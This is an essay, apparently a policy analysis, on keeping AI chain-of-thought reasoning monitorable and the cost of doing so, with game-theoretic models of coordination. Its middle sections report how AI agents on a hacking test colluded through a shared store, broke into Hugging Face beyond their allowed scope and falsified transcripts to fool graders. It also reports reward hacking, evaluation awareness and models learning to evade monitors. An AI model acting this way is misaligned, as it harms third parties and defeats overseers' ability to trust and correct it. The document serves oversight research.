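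The evidence for the link comes from comparing models. In December, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) compared the perplexity figures that OpenAI and Anthropic had published with the no-CoT results of the models they built on that pretraining. The correlation is strong, and architectural changes such as looping can increase no-CoT capability further. The post calls on all the leading companies to publish both figures for each model, as OpenAI already has.

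This correlation doesn't show which part of better pretraining is responsible. Models with lower perplexity tend to be larger, have more layers and have trained on more and better text. If depth explains most of the effect, a company could keep improving its models with wider layers and better data while limiting the number of layers. If the cause is better prediction itself, as the train example suggests, any route to lower perplexity will increase unwritten reasoning. Training models of equal depth to different levels of perplexity would help distinguish these explanations.

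### The UK institute's forecast and what followed

AISI had predicted much of this. Its May 2026 report *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor and colleagues, considers auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use, and investigating after something goes wrong. The report concludes that the foundations of all three are likely to erode unless someone intervenes effectively.

Over the following months, AISI tested unreleased frontier models and tracked the properties that make them monitorable. In December, Taylor and colleagues reported that many of those properties were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". These results are particularly strong evidence because AISI doesn't sell a model. It also tests models from more than one company, so a single OpenAI model's looping could not explain a general decline.

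According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers can't yet guarantee that AI agents will behave as intended, and recent incidents, including one during the institute's own testing, show that they sometimes don't. Tests before release may not reveal such problems. In Astra's system card, OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, limits what the alignment results show. A model may behave better when it suspects a test, so its good behaviour is weaker evidence of alignment. Researchers can currently often detect such suspicions by reading the CoT. If a later model formed them without writing them down, its test results would look just as good, and the testers would have less reason to doubt them.

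### The same payment buys less

The same monitorability tax can provide less protection as a model becomes able to do more without a CoT. Suppose a company accepts a constant tax to keep its model reasoning in text. At first the model can do only about 3 minutes' worth of human work without a CoT, so a plan that would take a person 15 minutes would usually have to appear in writing. Once the model can do 30 minutes' worth, the same plan may never appear, and the tax protects only against longer plans. The comparison is rough, because a time horizon for mathematics may not apply to planning.

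Less readable reasoning also raises the net tax. In the earlier example, monitors prevented $20 million worth of spoiled training, leaving the company with a net tax of $35 million. If the CoT revealed less the next year and the monitors prevented only $10 million worth, the net tax would rise to $45 million without any change by the company.

A company can try to make up for this by monitoring more. With Astra, OpenAI extended its monitoring for misalignment to all outside use of the model that involves tools, which it says takes a significant amount of compute. More capable monitors may also detect more in the same text. These measures slow the decline but require more resources, and they can't recover reasoning that the model never wrote.

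The effect on the tax depends on how a company or regulator defines the standard. If the standard is a practice, such as limiting opaque serial depth and not grading the CoT, the tax may stay fairly stable while the practice protects less each year. If the standard is a result, such as catching 95 percent of cheating, protection stays the same while the tax rises, because fewer and fewer of the most capable models can meet the standard. OpenAI's pledge to accept no further decline beyond a certain limit is a standard based on results, though the company hasn't given a number for the limit.

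### If better pretraining is the cause

A ban on latent reasoning would leave a company free to improve its models in every other way. But if better pretraining makes written reasoning less necessary, the ban wouldn't be enough to keep monitorability at its current level. The company would have to stop improving its pretrained models or release weaker ones, and so give up capability in every area.

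Freezing pretraining would probably put a company at a much larger disadvantage than avoiding looping and vector feedback. On the published evidence from small models, avoiding those two methods multiplies the training compute a company needs by at most about 1.7. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. If a company gave up all of that improvement, it would need about 6 times as much compute as its competitors after one year and 36 times as much after two. The figure for freezing pretraining could be lower, because some of the improvement comes from later training, or higher, because a freeze would prevent the company from using larger training budgets. Either way, the handicap would keep growing, whereas the lag from a fixed multiplier would stay constant.

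The company could still make progress through longer written reasoning. Pachocki's essay describes CoT monitoring as a way to watch the capability that comes from reasoning in text, so this progress is at least partly visible. Running smaller models for longer relies on the same idea. But the November study found that reinforcement learning, which teaches models to reason at length, can also make them better at controlling what they write.

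Some parts of the decline would be less expensive to reverse. The table lists the main possible causes, with a rough estimate of the cost of addressing each.

| Possible cause | What would slow or reverse it | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Graders that can see the CoT | Hiding the CoT from them | Small, apart from any gains from training the CoT |
| Reinforcement learning and model-generated data that raise controllability | Different training tasks and data, or extra training for monitorability | Unknown, possibly modest |
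| Looping | A limit on depth | A training multiplier of up to about 1.7 on current evidence |
| Better pretraining | Weaker pretrained models, or smaller ones that think for longer | Large, and growing every year if pretraining stops improving |

OpenAI is trying to find out whether it can reverse the rise in controllability in future models. If it can, it could regain part of what it lost with Astra without making its models less capable. The method Anwar and colleagues tested might also help, since it rewards a CoT for being informative about the answer. But a model trained this way can still work without informative reasoning, so the method would make it more likely to reason openly without making it depend on doing so again.

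Pachocki hopes to make up the rest by combining CoT monitoring with monitoring of the network's internal activity, and expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly constrain AI progress. Limiting architecture would still be worthwhile in the meantime. Better pretraining reduces the need for written reasoning over successive models, which gives developers time to measure the loss and respond. But feeding vectors back into the model could raise opaque serial depth a thousandfold in a single model.

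## What readable reasoning is worth

Readable reasoning can help people stop an AI system before it does harm and work out afterwards what it did. It can also show developers what a model has learned from training, and give courts and the public evidence they can follow. An incident in July 2026 tested all of these benefits. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and the agents' chains of thought (CoTs) became a main source of evidence about why they did it.

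### The Hugging Face incident

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each had to break into a target program through a specified flaw and retrieve a secret string, or "flag". Some tasks were impossible because the flaw didn't allow such an attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

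Each agent was meant to work alone, without communicating with the others. But about 1,200 of them found they could leave messages in a software store they all used, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to find out what had happened. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), drew on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and raw reasoning.

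### Stopping harm in time

OpenAI had CoT monitors but wasn't running them on these tests. It says its current monitoring system would have caught the early activity and alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Instead, OpenAI discovered the attack through a July 19 alert triggered by unusual use of credentials. The agents had begun taking secrets from Hugging Face's servers eight days earlier, and by then Hugging Face had already shut them out.

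OpenAI made that estimate itself, after it knew what the attack looked like. When it reviewed old transcripts, it also used hindsight to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. Signs other than the CoT could also have exposed the agents. OpenAI ran its automatic review system on some of the transcripts and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. The incident is good evidence that OpenAI should have been monitoring, but it doesn't show how much the CoT would have added. The best measurement of that is still Baker and colleagues' comparison of monitors with and without access to the CoT.

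A warning also has to reach someone who will act on it. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant these findings were, and the tests resumed. Under clearer rules that OpenAI has since set, staff must pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

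### Reconstructing what happened

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their flags would be checked. Early news coverage, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, had described the attack as an attempt to steal answers to the test. But the agents had worked out how to calculate their flags within hours of setting up the message board. They had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they believed a grader would read their transcripts and reject any flag they hadn't obtained in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

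The table compares what the reasoning revealed with what the investigators could probably have learned from actions and messages alone.

| Question | What the reasoning revealed | What actions and messages would probably have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Why did agents join the attack? | Of 100 that joined in the busiest hour, 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts | Agents taking private data, and some discussion of the grader |
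| Did they know it was out of bounds? | They often wrote that it was, and nearly always continued | A few objections on the message board |
| Whom did they want to deceive? | Automated graders and security checks, and only rarely people | False records, and messages about using them on the grader |
| Did any think of alerting a human? | Between three and six did, and none followed through | That none did |

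The counts are approximate. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had AI agents read most of the material and didn't have time to check the classification of motives closely. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5 percent of the attackers. The model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Wijk and colleagues couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

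Greenblatt wrote in September that the investigation had relied heavily on CoT, and that latent reasoning would have greatly undermined it. Alex Mallen, another AI safety researcher, doubted that the investigators could have uncovered half as much without CoT. Both want to preserve readable reasoning, but the table supports them on motives and on what the agents knew. Without CoT, the investigators could still have used the messages to give a fairly good account of who did what.

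Henry (2026) objects in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that transcripts are the system's own description of itself, and that these agents were trying to falsify them. The agents had developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, contain such false entries. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but they may have missed subtler cases.

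The agents falsified the record of their actions but did not try to alter their CoT, even though a grader with the full transcript could have read that too. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why, but they suggest one possibility: OpenAI tries not to train on CoTs, so the agents had never learned to guard against a grader reading them. If so, OpenAI got something valuable in return for the gains it gave up by leaving the CoT untrained. Greenblatt warns that agents capable of long latent reasoning could have used the same method to build an elaborate false story, with nothing in their CoT to expose it.

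### Finding out what training taught

A model can earn a reward for a good result while pursuing an aim the developer never intended. In one case OpenAI found, an agent tasked with re-creating a software package exploited an unknown flaw in the testing interface, copied the original package and received a high reward. The score looked like a success, but the CoT showed that the agent had considered whether this was allowed and concluded, "We just need solve. Fine."

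OpenAI used CoT monitors to review a training run that had contributed to the model behind most of the attack. As the run went on, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code and shared data with other agents without permission. Training had reinforced the complex cheating. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication began when agents that had learned to work in teams applied the habit where they shouldn't.

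Knowing the agents' reasons helps a developer choose a remedy. Clearer instructions would help agents that hadn't understood the rules, but these agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. Some also reasoned about helping their "peers" and volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks. OpenAI is now rewarding models for reporting that a task is broken and building training tasks that teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions.

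The diagnosis could still be wrong. OpenAI says only that rewarding this kind of cheating may have contributed to the model's behaviour. It could test the explanation by training a similar model without teamwork and checking whether message boards still appear. The CoT is most useful here for choosing which experiments to run.

According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that AI companies systematically log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones, including the motives behind them.

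### Evidence for courts and the public

In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability, and that advances in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI. They point to incidents besides the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI agents attacked the software service RubyGems in May, Anthropic agents sent a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini broke out of a test environment and hacked several companies.

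Their argument matters legally because the law often treats the same act differently depending on what someone knew. An AI agent can't be a defendant, but its developer can, and a court might ask whether the developer had warning that its agents would behave this way. Readable transcripts can help answer that. On May 12, two months before the attack, an agent in training wrote that it could communicate by uploading a note, and then left one asking other agents for a missing file. A judge can understand what the agent wrote without help. If the agent had reasoned in vectors, the court would need an expert to interpret them, and the other side could hire its own expert to dispute the method.

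An AI agent's written reasoning may not reflect how it actually reached a decision, so a court would have to compare it with the agent's actions, as it would with a human witness's testimony.

The evidence also has to be preserved and reach the people who need it. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that US state laws require developers to report safety incidents but don't specify what evidence they must keep. For the Hugging Face report, OpenAI allowed the investigators to publish no more than thirty raw CoT excerpts, to protect its intellectual property, so they had to paraphrase others. The public therefore depended on the investigators' interpretation of most of the evidence.

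### Who gets the benefit

Monitoring helps a developer find faults in training, and it can also prevent expensive accidents. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models and kept its largest planned run on hold, at what it calls significant cost. A warning in early July might have avoided some of that cost.

Most of the remaining benefit goes to parties other than the developer. Hugging Face had to deal with the break-in but had no say in whether OpenAI turned its monitors on. Other developers can learn from the published CoTs without paying for the investigation. Courts and regulators gain evidence that may count against the developer, so the developer has a reason to prefer that the evidence didn't exist.

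In the earlier example, a developer had a net tax of $35 million a year. Suppose that undetected misbehaviour would also do these outsiders $200 million worth of harm a year. If monitoring actions alone prevented 60 percent of that harm, and reading the CoT as well prevented 95 percent, the CoT would be worth $70 million a year to them. Keeping the CoT readable would leave the developer $35 million a year worse off, but society as a whole $35 million a year better off.

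The percentages come from Baker and colleagues' experiment on cheating in coding tasks, and the $200 million is invented. Nobody has a good estimate of the harm that CoT monitoring will prevent, and a few very severe accidents could account for most of it, so the total value of monitoring is very uncertain. How that value divides between the developer and the public is easier to predict, because the worst accidents would do far more damage than any one company could pay for.

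### The case that the value won't last

Korbak and colleagues acknowledged from the start that CoT monitoring lets some misbehaviour go unnoticed. It can also create false confidence. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. In such cases the monitor has little else to check the reasoning against.

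Models may also learn about the monitors, which is another reason to expect the same tax to bring less benefit each year. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of recent research, describes a finding that models evade monitors after training on text about how CoT monitoring works. Such text is now common on the internet, where developers get much of their training data. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes writes less when it is doing something it shouldn't and knows that a monitor is reading its CoT. OpenAI's Tomek Korbak says that monitors still worked reliably when they also saw the model's actions.

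Joshua Achiam of OpenAI went further during the September argument over Astra, calling CoT "a fundamentally unsound basis for safety" and saying that strategies built on keeping it readable would eventually fail. Achiam thought the effort to protect it had been worthwhile, but that people shouldn't take lasting reassurance from it and that persuading everyone to coordinate around such a brittle technique would be a serious strategic mistake.

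Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that people shouldn't break a useful tool early just because it will eventually fail, particularly without a replacement. Shavit also disputed the word "unsound", because researchers, many of them at OpenAI, have developed ways to measure how well CoT monitoring works and how far people can rely on it.

Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of models, called CoT "our best current tool for safety & interpretability" and said that losing it would be a major tragedy. Nanda was disagreeing both with people who thought CoT was already useless and with people who thought research like Nanda's would soon replace it. Nanda's opinion deserves extra weight because researchers in that field have more reason than most to promote their own work as the alternative.

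Achiam and Shavit disagree less than their exchange suggests. Achiam was mostly asking what safety should rest on in the long run, and Shavit what developers should do in the meantime. A company can accept Achiam's forecast and still pay the tax this year, because it can stop paying when the CoT no longer reveals enough. Returning to text after dropping it would be much harder. Mallen expects it to be enormously expensive once teams of agents depend on latent reasoning. A company therefore risks more by dropping text too early, when it may not be able to get it back, than by keeping it too long and wasting some money.

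Achiam's objection is stronger against plans that would take years to produce results. If CoT becomes uninformative within two years, an agreement that takes three years to negotiate will protect very little. Work on preserving CoT could also take time away from research into a replacement, though it doesn't have to. OpenAI, for example, is working on both.

### Monitoring actions instead

Most serious harm requires an action, such as running a command or sending money. A monitor can watch for such actions whatever the model's architecture, even if the model isn't open about its reasons. This may be enough for an agent with a narrow job. For example, if a customer-service agent starts scanning a company's network, a monitor can tell that something is wrong without reading the agent's CoT.

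Harmful actions are harder to detect when they resemble ordinary work. One agent in the July incident submitted malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository under a title that described it as diagnostics. A person who saw only the title would have had little reason to worry. Deliberate underperformance is even harder to detect, because the model performs worse than it could without doing anything forbidden.

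An agent's CoT may also mention a plan well before the agent carries it out, while an action monitor may have to wait for the first suspicious step. The false commands in the July transcripts are a further problem for monitors that rely on a log, because those monitors can only be as accurate as the log. Better security, such as recording commands on a machine that the agent can't reach, would help.

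### Translating internal activity into text

The most promising substitute describes the numbers inside the network in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do this with two copies of the model under study. The first copy writes a description of a list of numbers from inside the model, and the second has to reconstruct the list from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for a close reconstruction, so the description must contain much of the information in the original list.

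Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model apparently recognised that it was being tested but didn't write this down. Other methods supported the finding. Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that the translations showed such recognition on 26 percent of the problems in one coding benchmark. A CoT monitor could not have detected this, because it did not appear in the CoT.

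The training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly require the descriptions to be true. As Dubach notes, the descriptions can contain false claims and depend on which layer the tool examines, so auditors need other evidence before relying on them. Dubach also worries about developers rewarding models for internal activity that looks harmless in translation. Models could then learn to satisfy the translator, just as Baker and colleagues' model learned to satisfy the CoT monitor.

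Another difficulty is that translating everything would take far more computing than running the model. Each forward pass produces a list of numbers at every layer, and the translator, itself a copy of the model, writes a whole description for each list it reads. In practice, a monitor therefore has to select what to read.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives Anthropic's view of these tools as of December. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text looks tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such translation tools in production, though the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Lindsey says they have become more urgent because written reasoning may reveal less in future. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems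 without a chain of thought.

Nanda's team made a similar shift a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), from reverse-engineering whole models to more practical problems. Henry quotes the team's judgment that most existing techniques struggle with large models acting over long periods in complex environments. The July agents fit that description, and as far as the published reports show, nobody read their internal activity during the incident or afterwards. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model, so even its own researchers couldn't query it. But a transformer's parameters and the text it processed determine its internal numbers. If OpenAI has kept both, it could in principle run the model over the old transcripts and translate its internal activity.

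An OpenAI employee who posts as roon predicted in September that monitors based on internal activity would at least match CoT monitors within a year. Greenblatt doubted that strong methods would arrive so soon, and added that if they did overtake CoT, it might only be because CoT had lost its value.

### How a good substitute would change the sum

The CoT is worth only what it adds to the other tools a developer has. In the example above, monitoring actions prevented 60 percent of the harm and the CoT prevented a further 35 percent, worth $70 million a year. If a tool that read internal activity raised the share prevented without the CoT to 90 percent, the CoT would add only 5 percentage points, or $10 million. Society would then lose $25 million a year by insisting that models reason in text. The break-even point is where the other tools prevent 77.5 percent of the harm. A developer whose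 tools do better than that could switch to latent reasoning, take the efficiency gain and still provide enough oversight.

Until then, such tools are more useful alongside the CoT than in place of it. If a CoT monitor and an internal monitor each miss 20 percent of misbehaviour, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4 percent would get past both. A mismatch between what a model writes and what the translator finds would also be a warning.

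A substitute for readable reasoning would have to work on models trained for months to reason in vectors, which is a harder test than working on today's models. Today's models still reason in words, which probably makes their internal activity easier to describe. Outsiders would also have to trust the substitute's translations. A judge or a member of the public can read a CoT, but would have to take an expert's word that a translation was accurate.

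Developers could begin testing this on small models. They could train one model to reason in text and another to reason in vectors, teach both the same hidden misbehaviour, and compare how often a CoT monitor catches it in the first model with how often a translation tool catches it in the second.

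## How the size of the tax decides the level of coordination

The monitorability tax falls on the developer, but much of the benefit of readable reasoning goes to other people. In their 2025 policy report, Delaney and colleagues argue that the kind of coordination needed depends on how large the tax is compared with that benefit. An understanding between companies may be enough if the tax is small, but a large tax may require a law or an international agreement.

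### From the tax to the choice of measure

The argument depends on two premises. The first is that a design without readable reasoning could do the same work for less, since otherwise no developer would want to switch to it. The second is that reading a model's chain of thought (CoT) protects people other than the developer. Without that protection, those people would have no reason to object to the switch.

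*On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, a summary of the report by one of its authors, describes which measures suit which circumstances. If the cost is fairly low, companies could simply agree to keep their models' reasoning readable. A government could instead require it of all sufficiently advanced models, or buy only models that meet a standard. If governments fear that research will move abroad or that their own industry will fall behind, they may need an international agreement.

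Readable reasoning is worth keeping if its benefit to society exceeds the tax, but choosing the level of coordination also requires knowing who benefits. A developer doesn't need persuading to keep reasoning readable if its own benefit exceeds the tax. Benefits to its rivals can support a pact, because each developer can offer the others the same protection in return, but benefits to the public can't support one in this way because the public isn't a party to it.

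### An illustration with two developers

A simple example with invented numbers makes the rule exact. Two developers, A and B, each gain 2 units of money a year from monitoring their own AI model. A developer "leaves" when it switches to a design that monitors can't read, which saves it the tax but loses it the gain of 2. Its departure costs the other developer 3 a year, through lost customers and accidents that damage trust in the whole industry, and it costs the public 20.

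If both stay, each scores zero. With a tax of 4, the scores are as follows.

| | B stays | B leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A stays | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −3, B: 2 |
| A leaves | A: 2, B: −3 | A: −1, B: −1 |

Whatever B does, A scores 2 more by leaving. If B stays, A scores 2 instead of 0, and if B leaves, A scores −1 instead of −3. The same is true of B, so both leave and each ends up 1 worse off than if both had stayed. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and both developers would benefit from a pact to stay.

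Changing the tax changes the kind of problem.

| Tax | Gain from leaving alone | Each developer's score if both leave | Total for society if both leave | What keeps reasoning readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −4 | −48 | Self-interest |
| 4 | 2 | −1 | −42 | A pact between the developers |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | −38 | Public authority |
| 26 | 24 | 21 | 2 | Nothing, and society is better off without a rule |

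With a tax of 6, the developers would gain nothing from a pact to stay, because each is better off when both leave. But the public loses 40 when they leave, so a government that counted everyone's interests would make them stay. If the tax is above 25, the developers' gain from leaving exceeds the total harm, and a rule against leaving would make society worse off.

The boundaries come from adding up who loses when a developer leaves:

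- Self-interest is enough if the tax is below the developer's own benefit, which is 2.
- A pact can work if the tax is below that benefit plus the harm to the rival, which is 2 + 3, or 5.
- A public rule is worthwhile if the tax is below the sum of all the losses, which is 2 + 3 + 20, or 25.

Part of the 3 may be business that moves to the cheaper rival. The tax the rival escapes already includes the profit on those customers, so the two amounts cancel out in society's total.

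The lowest range has real examples. Pachocki writes that when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, it hid the CoT from users to protect the CoT from pressure to supervise it. No law or agreement required this. OpenAI also had a commercial motive, because hiding the CoT made it harder for rivals to train their own models on it, but Pachocki calls that secondary.

An industry norm can work at a slightly higher tax, depending on its wording. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI companies, advises developers, "all else equal", not to train chains of thought to "look nice". Under that wording, developers don't have to give up a better model for a more readable one, so a company could comply and still switch to the less readable model when the tax became substantial.

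A pact in the middle range also leaves each developer tempted to cheat. With a tax of 4, either developer would gain 2 a year by leaving in secret. Suppose its rival finds out after a year and leaves too, so that both score −1 from then on. If the developer values each year at 80 percent of the year before, its later losses add up to 4, which is more than the 2 it gained. If its rival takes two years to find out, the developer gains 3.6 and later loses only 3.2, so it does better by cheating.

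### The same reasoning with two countries

A national rule faces a similar problem if some of the harm crosses borders. Suppose A and B are in different countries, and each departure does 20 worth of public harm, 10 at home and 10 abroad. Each government counts only its own developer's profits and its own citizens' losses.

If a government lets its developer leave, its country saves the tax but loses 2 in monitoring benefits and suffers 10 in harm at home. So if the tax is below 12, the government will require readable reasoning whatever the other country does. With a tax of 6, it does this without an agreement. With a tax of 15, its country gains 3 by leaving and the other country loses 13 (3 for its developer and 10 for its public). If both countries leave, each scores −10. The governments are then in the same position as the two developers with a tax of 4, and an agreement would benefit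 both. This holds up to a tax of 25.

The limit of 12 depends on how much of the harm a country suffers itself. A small country that bore 1 of the 20 would act alone only if the tax were below 3. The limit also holds only if the developer stays where it is. If the developer moves its research abroad in response to a national rule, the country loses the industry and is still exposed to harm from across the border.

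Governments may also care about being ahead for its own sake. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) says the White House approves of competition between AI companies because it doesn't want to lose the American edge over China. Suppose each government in the example values being ahead at 8 and being behind at −8. A government that leaves while the other stays now gains an extra 8, so a government will act alone only if the tax is below 4. With a tax of 6, each is tempted to leave, although each would score −19 if both left. The advantage of 8 disappears when both leave, because neither is then ahead. Rivalry therefore makes governments less willing to act alone, but it doesn't make the race more valuable to them jointly.

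A higher tax does not always call for a higher level of coordination. A moderate tax can require an international agreement if the countries are close rivals or if most of the harm they cause falls on other countries. A much higher tax may need only a national law if the developers and the people they endanger are all in one country.

### The guess that coordination fails above a multiplier of 3

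In the post on the policy report, the author guesses that coordination will stop working and neuralese will prevail if readable reasoning makes models too inefficient, and tentatively puts the limit at a multiplier of about 3. The post gives no calculation for this figure and doesn't specify whether it applies to training a model or running it. The figure is one author's opinion and doesn't appear in the report's summary.

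The guess is about what companies and governments will manage to do, and a rule could still be worthwhile above that limit. In the illustration, public authority is useful for taxes from 5 to 25, but developers facing taxes that high would have strong reasons to oppose a law, evade it or move. A threshold of 3 would mean that these efforts usually succeed once readable reasoning triples the cost.

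To compare a multiplier with the benefits, we first have to convert it into money. The tax is the cost of the cheaper design multiplied by one less than the multiplier. If the cheaper design costs 2 a year in the illustration's units, a multiplier of 3 is a tax of 4, which a pact could handle, and a multiplier of 10 is a tax of 18, which would need public authority. If the cheaper design costs 20, a multiplier of 1.25 is a tax of 5, the limit for a pact, and a multiplier of 3 is a tax of 40, which is more than readable reasoning is worth to anyone. So as companies spend more on compute, the same multiplier becomes harder to justify, unless the harm that monitoring prevents also grows.

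The argument for a threshold near 3 is stronger if the multiplier applies to training. At the sixfold yearly rate of improvement estimated by Ho and colleagues, a multiplier of 3 equals about seven months of progress. The ten best models in late 2025 were only about four months apart, so a company that accepted such a tax alone could fall behind all its main competitors. If the developers of all ten accepted it, their order wouldn't change. But a developer outside the agreement that was less than seven months behind could overtake them by using the design that needs less compute. On this reading, the largest tax an agreement can survive depends on how far behind the nearest outsider is.

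In the published experiments on small models, the training multiplier was 1.7 or less, which is below the threshold. Delaney and colleagues surveyed safety researchers, whose median guess was 10, well above the threshold. Whether the multiplier for a frontier model is closer to 1.7 or to 10 matters more than whether the threshold is 3 or, say, 4.

Freezing pretraining to keep models monitorable could also push the tax past the threshold, even without latent reasoning. If a freeze forfeited the full sixfold yearly improvement, the tax would pass 3 after about seven months. A pact that seemed easy to keep when the companies signed it could therefore become too burdensome within a year.

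### When the tax is unknown or uneven

Developers have to choose a level of coordination before they know the size of the tax, because measuring it requires a strong model without readable reasoning. By the time such a model exists, its developer will have paid for most of the research. Redwood Research points out that a company spends less if it abandons an insufficiently monitorable design early in development. Waiting for a precise measurement would therefore give developers more information but make their choice harder to act on.

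The tax also differs between companies. A developer with spare compute can absorb an inefficient design more easily than one short of compute, and a developer that relies on CoT monitoring to find faults in training recovers more of the tax. Averages can therefore be misleading. With a tax of 4 for A and 6 for B, A scores −1 and B scores 1 if both leave. A wants a pact but B has no reason to sign one, so a pact can survive only if it suits the developer with the most to gain from leaving.

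A low tax can even weaken a developer's bargaining position. Suppose A's tax is 1 and B's is 4. A will stay whatever B does, so B can leave, gain 2 and impose a loss of 3 on A. B has no reason to join a pact, because A is already doing everything the pact would require of A. A could pay B between 2 and 3 to stay, but it can't credibly threaten to leave if B does, because leaving would make A worse off.

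Uncertainty makes agreement easier in this case. Suppose both developers know that one will have a tax of 4 and the other a tax of 1, but not which. Without a pact, each has an even chance of gaining 2 or losing 3, an average loss of 0.5, so both would do better to sign. If they knew who had the higher tax, that developer would refuse. Developers therefore have a reason to negotiate early, before they learn from their research who would gain most from latent reasoning. The pact would still need enforcement, because one developer will later regret signing it.

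### What developers believe about one another

In the illustration, leaving saves the same amount whatever the rival does. In a real market, the tax may rise when a rival leaves, because customers then have a cheaper alternative. Suppose the tax is 1 while both developers stay, but 4 for a developer whose rival has left. If both are staying, a developer that left on its own would be worse off by 1, so neither wants to go first. If one has already left, the other scores −3 by staying and −1 by leaving too. Both staying and both leaving are therefore stable, and which one happens depends on what each developer expects the other to do.

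A developer in this position scores −1 if it leaves, whatever its rival has done. If it stays, it scores 0 if its rival has stayed too and −3 if its rival has left. It should leave if it thinks the chance that its rival has already left is more than one in three. It could be wrong, and its departure would then give the rival a good reason to leave as well.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures in labour markets and AI governance, describes a much greater loss from being left behind. It argues that a developer that holds back while its competitors advance risks elimination, which makes voluntary restraint fragile. If staying alone meant a loss of 30 instead of 3 in the example, a developer should leave when it saw more than a 1-in-30 chance that its rival had left. The paper presents its claim as an assessment, not a proof, and a company with other products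 and plenty of money might survive falling behind for a while.

The news report that GPT-6 Astra loops brought developers close to this situation. A rival might have concluded from it that OpenAI had given up on readable reasoning, and felt free to do the same. Pachocki said the quick reply was meant to prevent "a race into unmonitorability" started by confused reporting. The reply gave outsiders some idea of Astra's depth, but they had to take OpenAI's word for it.

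In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) propose regular disclosures, partly because they think competition may discourage developers from preserving monitorability. They argue that most leading developers appear to regard it as important, but each may hesitate to accept the monitorability tax without assurance that its competitors will too. Shared disclosures could provide that assurance and would also make it embarrassing to let monitorability decline, although Davies and Bearman concede that embarrassment may not be enough. OpenAI reported Astra's lower monitorability, drew heavy criticism and released the model anyway.

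Disclosure is most useful when developers would stay if they trusted one another. With a tax of 6 in the original illustration, however, each developer prefers that both leave. Proof that a rival has stayed would only show a developer that it could leave first.

### What a race model adds

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how the number of competitors and their knowledge of one another affect the precautions they take. The model is about AI disasters in general, but it fits well the case of a developer that gives up readable reasoning to get ahead.

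In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of succeeding and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each other team, where e is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, so at an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

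A team that trims its safety slightly is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, these effects balance at

safety = µ ÷ (e × n)

Here n is the number of teams, and safety can't go above 1. The table gives the resulting risk of disaster when µ and e are both 1. When µ is 1, dropping every precaution helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible capability to the highest.

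| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% |

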